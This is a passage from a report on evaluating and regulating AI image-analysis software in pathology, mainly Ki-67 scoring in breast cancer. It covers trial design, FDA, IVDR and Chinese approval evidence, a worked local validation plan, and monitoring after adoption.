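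ISRCTN lists the trials as non-randomised because the weeks followed a planned sequence. If a department's rota also repeats every two weeks, one pathologist may always be on duty in the AI weeks. Staff who know the sequence could also hold back a difficult case until the software is available. Choosing the weeks at random, and announcing each choice as late as possible, would reduce both risks.

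In CONFIDENT-B, pathologists using AI were about 32% less likely to need immunohistochemistry, after adjustment. The 95% interval ran from 12% to 65%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial also found significant time savings and an estimated saving of about €3,000 on stains. UMC Utrecht has since made AI a standard part of its work on breast cancer.

The results for prostate biopsies were more mixed. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, note that some laboratories use immunohistochemistry on every case to avoid delays. Software can save many more stains in those laboratories than in ones that order stains only when in doubt. According to Deman and colleagues, CONFIDENT-P showed a reduction in stains but did not confirm the reduction in hands-on time reported by earlier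 studies in controlled conditions.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned Ki-67 or TIL software in routine care. Such a trial would be feasible for a large laboratory. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in turnaround, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

Here s is the standard deviation of turnaround between cases, and d is the difference the hospital wants to detect. At hospital A in Articulate Pro, s was about 70 hours. Detecting a 30-hour difference would take about 85 cases in each group, and detecting a 10-hour difference would take about 770. The larger trial would last about nine months at Fimlab, which handles 2,100 breast biopsies a year, if turnaround varied as much there and every biopsy qualified. Assigning whole weeks to each group, rather than individual cases, would require more cases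 because those in the same week share staff and backlog.

Assigning individual cases is more efficient, but pathologists may learn from the software and apply what they learn to cases they score without it. That would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the benefit. With either method, the analysis should keep every case in its assigned group, including those the software fails to score.

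The trial would also need to check accuracy, because turnaround could improve while scores got worse. Several pathologists could rescore a random sample from both groups without the software and without knowing which cases had used AI. If the sample included extra cases near the cut-off, the trial could show whether AI had put fewer patients on the wrong side of it.

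## What approval proves and what a hospital must test itself

Few hospitals will run a trial before buying software. Most start from a regulator's decision, which applies to a stated purpose and often to particular stains and scanners. That decision cannot show how well the product works on the hospital's own slides, and it may be based on less evidence than buyers expect.

### Clearance in the United States

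Most of this software reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Ventana's Virtuoso system obtained clearance for Ki-67 in February 2012. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Virtuoso System for IHC Ki-67 (30-9)* (2012), describes the evidence for that clearance.

The pathologist chose the areas and the software counted the nuclei in them. At each of three sites, one pathologist scored about 120 breast cancers through a microscope, on a screen and with the software, with seven days between methods. Ventana's own target was for the software and the microscope to put at least 75% of tumours on the same side of a 10% cut-off. Because manual scores vary so much, the FDA asked for a fourth site. Agreement across the four sites was 81% to 88%.

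According to the product's labelling, the antibody's correlation with clinical outcome "has not been established". The clearance therefore concerned analytical validity, and it did not show whether the software could find the right area to count.

Ventana needed a second clearance before customers could use the system with a newer staining machine. The decision summary, also reproduced by Innolitics, gives these results for the software at three sites:

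| Site | Tumours high by microscope that the software also called high | Tumours low by microscope that the software also called low | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 of 77 (68%) | 40 of 41 (98%) | 78% |
| 2 | 54 of 67 (81%) | 43 of 45 (96%) | 87% |
| 3 | 59 of 69 (86%) | 49 of 50 (98%) | 91% |

All three sites met the 75% target for overall agreement, but such a target cannot show whether the disagreements run mostly in one direction. Here, 48 of the 52 disagreements were tumours that the pathologist called high and the software called low. The pathologists may have scored too high, but if site 1 had switched to the software and kept its cut-off, about a third of the tumours it called high would have been called low.

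Software that marks areas of a slide to help with diagnosis must meet more demanding rules, which would apply to a program for finding invasion. eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* requires the maker to measure how results vary between operators, scanners and sites, compare users' accuracy with and without the software, and describe in the labelling the situations in which the product may fail. The FDA reviewed Virtuoso under an older regulation for immunohistochemistry. Hospitals should check which regulation a product falls under, because "FDA-cleared" can refer to quite different evidence.

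#### A breast cancer program cleared in 2026

ArteraAI Breast estimates the risk that a breast cancer will spread to distant organs. It uses H&E slides from surgery and the patient's age, tumour size and lymph node status. It does not report a Ki-67 index or a TIL score, but FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* is still useful to buyers of tools that do, because it describes a thorough test of scanning. Three laboratories each scanned slides from the same 50 tumours on five days with two scanner models, so every tumour had 15 results per model.

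On the Philips scanner, 47 of the 50 tumours fell in the same risk group on every scan. One of the other three was low-risk on all five scans at one laboratory and high-risk on all five at another. Three of the 50 had a different usual risk group on the Leica scanner than on the Philips. The AI model was locked, so it had not changed between scans.

In 1,271 patients from three US centres, 8.7% of the high-risk group and 0.9% of the low-risk group had distant spread within five years. This is good evidence of clinical validity but not of clinical utility.

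The clearance includes a plan, agreed with the FDA in advance, that lets Artera add other scanners without a new clearance. A hospital whose scanner is added this way should ask the company for the test results.

Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counts seven AI products for whole-slide images that the FDA had authorised by late April 2026. It omits Virtuoso, so the true figure is higher, but hospitals still have few authorised products to choose from.

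#### Tests that a laboratory makes itself

A US hospital may instead build its own program. In May 2024 the FDA changed its regulations to state that they covered tests made by laboratories. A federal court in Texas struck down the change on 31 March 2025, and the FDA restored the old wording on 19 September (Federal Register, 2025).

The FDA therefore generally does not require clearance for a laboratory-developed test. According to Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, this exemption covers only tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. A program that one hospital builds and another uses would not qualify, and a commercial program sold "for research use only" may not either. Even where the exemption applies, federal laboratory rules require the hospital to establish the test's accuracy and precision before reporting patients' results.

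### Certification in Europe and registration in China

In the European Union, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers software that analyses patients' tissue. For most such products, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews the maker's evidence and issues a certificate. The evidence must cover analytical performance, clinical performance and the scientific link between the measurement and the disease. The regulation does not generally require proof of clinical utility.

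Ibex Medical Analytics announced IVDR certification for software that scores Ki-67 and two hormone receptors, LabMedica reported on 24 July 2026. The certification covers biopsies and surgical specimens. Ibex says the Ki-67 program "aligns with" the recommendations of the Ki67 Working Group and another expert panel. Ibex's announcement does not specify whether the program counts cells in a hot spot or across the whole tumour, which antibodies and scanners it supports, or which cut-off it uses.

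The public evidence is also thin. The announcement cites reference 8 for its 94% accuracy figure, but reference 8 is a guideline on hormone receptors. Its reference list appears to be one entry short, and the intended source is probably reference 7, a conference presentation from 2026. The announcement omits the number of slides and patients and does not define accuracy. It also reports that agreement between readers improved by 10%, but readers can agree more without being more accurate.

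The notified body may have seen much better data. Makers of higher-risk tests, including those for diagnosing or staging cancer, must write a summary of safety and performance for the public. A hospital should ask Ibex for that summary and for the instructions for use, which define what the certificate covers.

The certificate is not valid in the United States. Ibex states that it has one FDA-cleared product and that others are for research use only. The cleared product is for prostate biopsies, according to CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025).

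#### When the EU's AI rules will apply

The EU's AI Act will add requirements for data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that diagnostic software that needs assessment by a notified body will have to comply with both the AI Act and the IVDR.

These duties were due to begin in August 2027. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* summarises an amendment that postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date is now law. An IVDR certificate from 2026 is therefore no evidence that a product meets the high-risk AI rules. The requirements could change again, because the European Commission has proposed regulating AI in medical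 devices and diagnostics mainly through the laws for those products.

#### China

China's National Medical Products Administration classifies AI medical software by its purpose and how established its algorithm is. Under 2021 guidance, a program with a relatively new algorithm belongs in Class III, the highest-risk class, if it helps doctors make decisions, for example by identifying diseased areas. A program that only processes or measures data normally belongs in Class II. A Ki-67 counter and a program that marks invasion could therefore need different evidence, even if one company sells them together. A hospital should check that the registration certificate covers the specific task, not just another function of the same product.

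### Why validating a scanner does not validate an algorithm

Many hospitals have already validated their scanners so that pathologists can diagnose from a screen. They usually follow a guideline from the College of American Pathologists (2021), which also accredits laboratories. The guideline recommends that the same pathologist diagnose at least 60 cases from both the glass slide and the digital image, with at least two weeks between the two readings. If the two diagnoses match in fewer than 95% of cases, the hospital should investigate.

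This procedure tests whether a person reaches the same diagnosis from both. Suppose a tumour has 1,000 nuclei, of which 180 are brown and 40 are just too pale to reach a program's colour threshold, so the index is 18%. A new scanner that records brown slightly darker could push the pale nuclei over the threshold and raise the index to 22%. The pathologist would diagnose the same cancer from either image, so all 60 cases could match even if the software's scores crossed a 20% cut-off.

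Global Engage's *Guidelines For Validating Whole Slide Imaging For Diagnostic Purposes* states that the College's guidelines of 2013 and 2021 cover only visual reading and exclude image analysis and AI. The FDA's category for slide-viewing software also excludes AI that analyses images.

Evidence for one algorithm does not carry over to another either. *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models* (McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues) compared ten programs' HER2 scores on 1,124 slides from 733 patients with breast cancer. For the typical pair of programs, the four-level scores matched on 65.1% of slides, with a kappa of 0.51. The programs agreed well on strongly positive tumours and poorly on faintly stained ones. The differences came more from how they interpreted the stain than from how they found tumour cells. Ki-67 uses a different scale, but faint staining makes it harder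 to score too.

#### Guidance on image analysis

The College of American Pathologists has a guideline for image analysis, but it concerns HER2. *Quantitative Image Analysis of HER2 Immunohistochemistry for Breast Cancer* (2019) recommends that laboratories validate the software before use, train staff for their particular roles and continue quality control afterwards. Imaging Technology News (2019) reports that the College recommends comparing the software's results with another validated method, such as a HER2 gene test, or with images that experts have scored by consensus. Ki-67 has no equivalent gene test, so a panel of pathologists is the practical choice.

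The College of American Pathologists (2019) also advises the pathologist who signs the report to check that the software analysed the correct area, and to look at both the marked-up image and the result. This advice is still sensible, but the College now lists the guideline as inactive and no longer updates it.

*2025 checklist* (Newitt, 2026) reports that accreditation rules now require laboratories to identify, control and monitor risks in advance. Laboratories should start doing so when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow, which would include AI software. The requirement does not specify how many slides to test or how much disagreement to accept.

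STARD-AI, a 2025 checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic AI, can help a hospital read a vendor's study. It covers how the researchers obtained and divided their data, which version of the AI they tested, and how they looked for differences between groups of patients. Compliance is a sign of open reporting, but a study can follow every item and still show that a product works badly.

### What a local test can settle

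A hospital can test whether software counts accurately on its own slides, but it usually has too few patients to test whether the scores predict outcomes. In the ArteraAI study, 45 of 1,271 patients had distant spread within five years. A hospital that treated 300 similar patients would expect about 11 such cases. It therefore has to rely on published studies for clinical validity, and check that its software version, specimen type and unit of measurement match those used in the studies.

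The following plan is for a hospital that wants to use software to score Ki-67 in breast cancer. The hospital tests 3,000 tumours a year and uses a 20% cut-off. The numbers are illustrative unless they come from named guidance.

#### Define the use

The hospital first writes down what it will use the software for: which patients and specimens, which antibody, staining machine and scanner, whether the score is global or from a hot spot, and what doctors will do above and below the cut-off. It also decides whether the pathologist will see the software's score before forming an opinion. If doctors act at 5% and 30% instead of 20%, the hospital's test needs enough tumours with scores near both cut-offs.

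#### Choose the cases

The main sample should consist of consecutive cases, because these include the small biopsies, pale stains and folded sections that researchers often leave out. The number depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the agreement rate. Suppose it expects the software and the reference to put 90% of tumours on the same side of the cut-off, and wants a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way:

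n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d² = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139

Here p is the expected agreement and d is the margin. If 12% of cases drop out, as they did with the better program in Groningen, the hospital must start with 158 cases. It would collect these in about 13 working days, while a hospital with 300 tumours a year would need six months. A margin of 3 points would require 385 scored cases. If agreement turned out to be only 80%, a margin of 5 points would require 246.

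The hospital then adds 60 tumours that its original reports placed between 15% and 25%. It should select them by the reported score, because selecting by the software's score would miss a tumour that truly scores 20% but the software puts at 35%. If agreement among these 60 is 75%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, which is rough but enough to reveal a serious problem.

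The two samples need separate results, because a combined figure would describe neither ordinary practice nor borderline tumours. For example, agreement of 90% in the 139 consecutive cases and 75% in the 60 extra ones would average about 85%.

#### Obtain a reference score

Three pathologists score every slide independently, using the hospital's counting rule and without seeing the software's result. The median of their scores is the reference standard. If a count takes 9 minutes, the median time for the global method on surgical specimens, each pathologist will need about 33 hours to score 218 slides. This is probably the most time-consuming part of the validation, but the hospital can reuse the scores whenever the software or scanner changes.

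The same scores also show how closely the pathologists agree with one another. If each matches the other two on only 85% of tumours, it would be unreasonable to reject software for failing to reach 95%.

#### Fix the limits in advance

Before anyone sees the software's results, the hospital decides what it will accept. It might require that:

- the lower end of the 95% interval for agreement at the cut-off is at least 80%
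- the average difference from the panel is no more than 2 percentage points
- the limits of agreement are within 10 points either way for tumours that score below 40%
- the software fails to score no more than 10% of consecutive cases

To meet the first limit, the software would have to agree with the panel on at least 121 of 139 tumours. Virtuoso would have met the same standard at only one of the three sites in its second clearance, because the lower ends of its intervals were 70%, 79% and 84%.

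The hospital should also count how often the software scores higher than the panel and how often it scores lower. If they disagree on 18 tumours and the software scores higher on 15, chance is unlikely to explain the imbalance. The cause may be a stain or scanner setting that the vendor can correct.

#### Repeat the scans

Staff scan 30 of the slides three times on every scanner the hospital will use, on different days. Half of these slides are near the cut-off. For a tumour near 20%, the hospital might accept a standard deviation of up to 1 percentage point between scans, which is close to the 1.1 points that the worst scanner variation in the Aiforia poster would imply. Staff should also run the software twice on the same image file. A locked model should normally return the same score, so a difference suggests that a setting has changed or the program contains some randomness.

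#### Run the software silently

For the next four weeks, the software scores every new case while pathologists work as usual without seeing its results. At 3,000 tumours a year, this adds about 240 cases without affecting any patient's report. This trial period can reveal faults that a prepared set of slides would miss, such as an image that never reaches the software or a score that returns to the wrong patient's record.

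Some large differences between the tool's score and the pathologist's will be due to the pathologist's mistake. The hospital needs a rule for these cases from the start, such as having a second pathologist review any case in which the two scores differ by more than 10 points. If the original report was wrong, the hospital must correct it and tell the patient's doctor.

#### Measure the time

Silent running cannot show whether the software saves time, because nobody is using its results. After the silent run, the hospital can let pathologists use the software in randomly chosen weeks over two months and work without it in the others. Staff record the total time per case, including checks, corrections and slides that need manual scoring. In a sample of cases, pathologists should also lock in their own score before they see the software's, as in Articulate Pro.

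#### Decide

If the software meets every limit, the hospital can adopt it. If it fails only near the cut-off, the hospital could have pathologists count by hand whenever the software reports a score between 15% and 25%, and use the software's score otherwise. If a quarter of tumours fall in that range, the software would still score the other three quarters.

Changing a setting or the cut-off may fix a constant bias, but the hospital must then test the adjusted software on new cases. If the software fails without a clear cause, the hospital should not use it for patients, even if it is certified.

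#### Which limits come from guidance

| Limit | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for validating diagnosis from a screen | At least 60 | Guidance, for visual reading only |
| Gap between reading glass and digital slides | At least two weeks | Guidance, for visual reading only |
| Agreement below which to investigate | 95% | Guidance, for visual reading only |
| Pathologist checks the area, marked-up image and result | Every case | Guidance for HER2, now inactive |
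| Consecutive cases for Ki-67 | 139 with usable scores | Calculated from an illustrative target |
| Extra cases near the cut-off | 60 | Illustrative |
| Limits for agreement, bias, failures and repeat scans | As listed above | Illustrative |
| Length of silent running | Four weeks | Illustrative |

Trained pathologists often fall short of 95% agreement on whether a tumour is above or below a Ki-67 cut-off, so the standard hospitals use to validate scanners, 60 cases and 95% agreement, does not transfer directly to Ki-67 software.

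### Monitoring after adoption

Software that passes can still become inaccurate later, when a laboratory changes a reagent or a scanner lamp ages. The College's 2019 guideline calls for ongoing quality control but covers only HER2, so the numbers below are illustrative.

#### Scores, overrides and failures

Each month, the hospital plots the distribution of Ki-67 scores and the share above the cut-off. If half of its tumours normally score above the cut-off and it tests 250 a month, that share has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. An alert set at three standard errors would be triggered when the share fell below about 40% or rose above about 60%. For a hospital with 25 tumours a month, the same rule would put the limits at 20% and 80%, which are too far apart to be useful.

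Small hospitals therefore need another safeguard, and large ones benefit from it too. Technicians can stain a section from the same control block with every batch, scan it and run the software on it. The tissue barely changes from one section to the next, so a steady rise or fall in the index points to the stain, the scanner or the software. *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence* (Li, 2026) also recommends regular calibration with standard colour targets and focus slides.

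The hospital should record how often pathologists override the software and how often it fails to score a slide. A rising override rate is a warning sign, and a rate that falls almost to zero may be one too, because pathologists may have stopped checking. Mayo's pathologists edited about 7% of cases, but each hospital should compare its override rate with the rate from its own first months of use.

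#### Blinded rechecks and a stop rule

To check whether the reported scores are right, a pathologist rescores 20 randomly chosen cases each month without seeing the software's result or the original report. The score distribution and the override rate can't show this. If the new and reported scores normally fall on opposite sides of the cut-off in 10% of cases, the hospital would expect about two disagreements a month.

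The hospital could suspend the software when there are five or more. With a normal rate of 10%, this would happen by chance in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the true rate had risen to 30%, the rule would detect the problem in the first month about three times in four. A lower threshold would detect it sooner but cause more false alarms.

The hospital should also stop using the tool at once if a score reaches the wrong patient's record, or if the control tissue gives results outside its accepted range twice in a row. Someone must have the authority to stop it without waiting for a committee, and the laboratory must keep enough pathologists practised at scoring by hand. Once staff have found the cause, they recheck the borderline cases reported since the last satisfactory test and notify the maker.

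#### Retesting after a change

Ventana had to seek a new clearance to add one staining machine. A hospital that changes its equipment should likewise retest the software, although the amount of testing depends on the change.

| Change | Test | New pathologist scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Run the old and new versions on the same stored images | No |
| Scanner, or its settings | Rescan the original glass slides | No |
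| Antibody, detection kit or staining machine | Stain neighbouring sections by the old and new methods | Yes |

When both software versions analyse the same images, every difference between their scores comes from the update. The hospital already has the panel's scores for those images, so it can see which version agrees with the panel more closely. It should run this test even for updates the vendor describes as minor, since the test takes little more than computing time. The hospital should not share the images with the vendor, because a version trained on them would appear more accurate than it is.

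A new stain is harder to deal with because it also changes the pathologists' scores, so the hospital may need to set a new cut-off and retest the software.

All of this depends on having the original material. Li notes that the College requires US laboratories to keep glass slides and tissue blocks for at least ten years, but that no formal guideline covers digital images and some institutions delete them after three to six months. A hospital should exempt its verification images from deletion and store them with the panel's scores and a record of the software version, stain and scanner settings.
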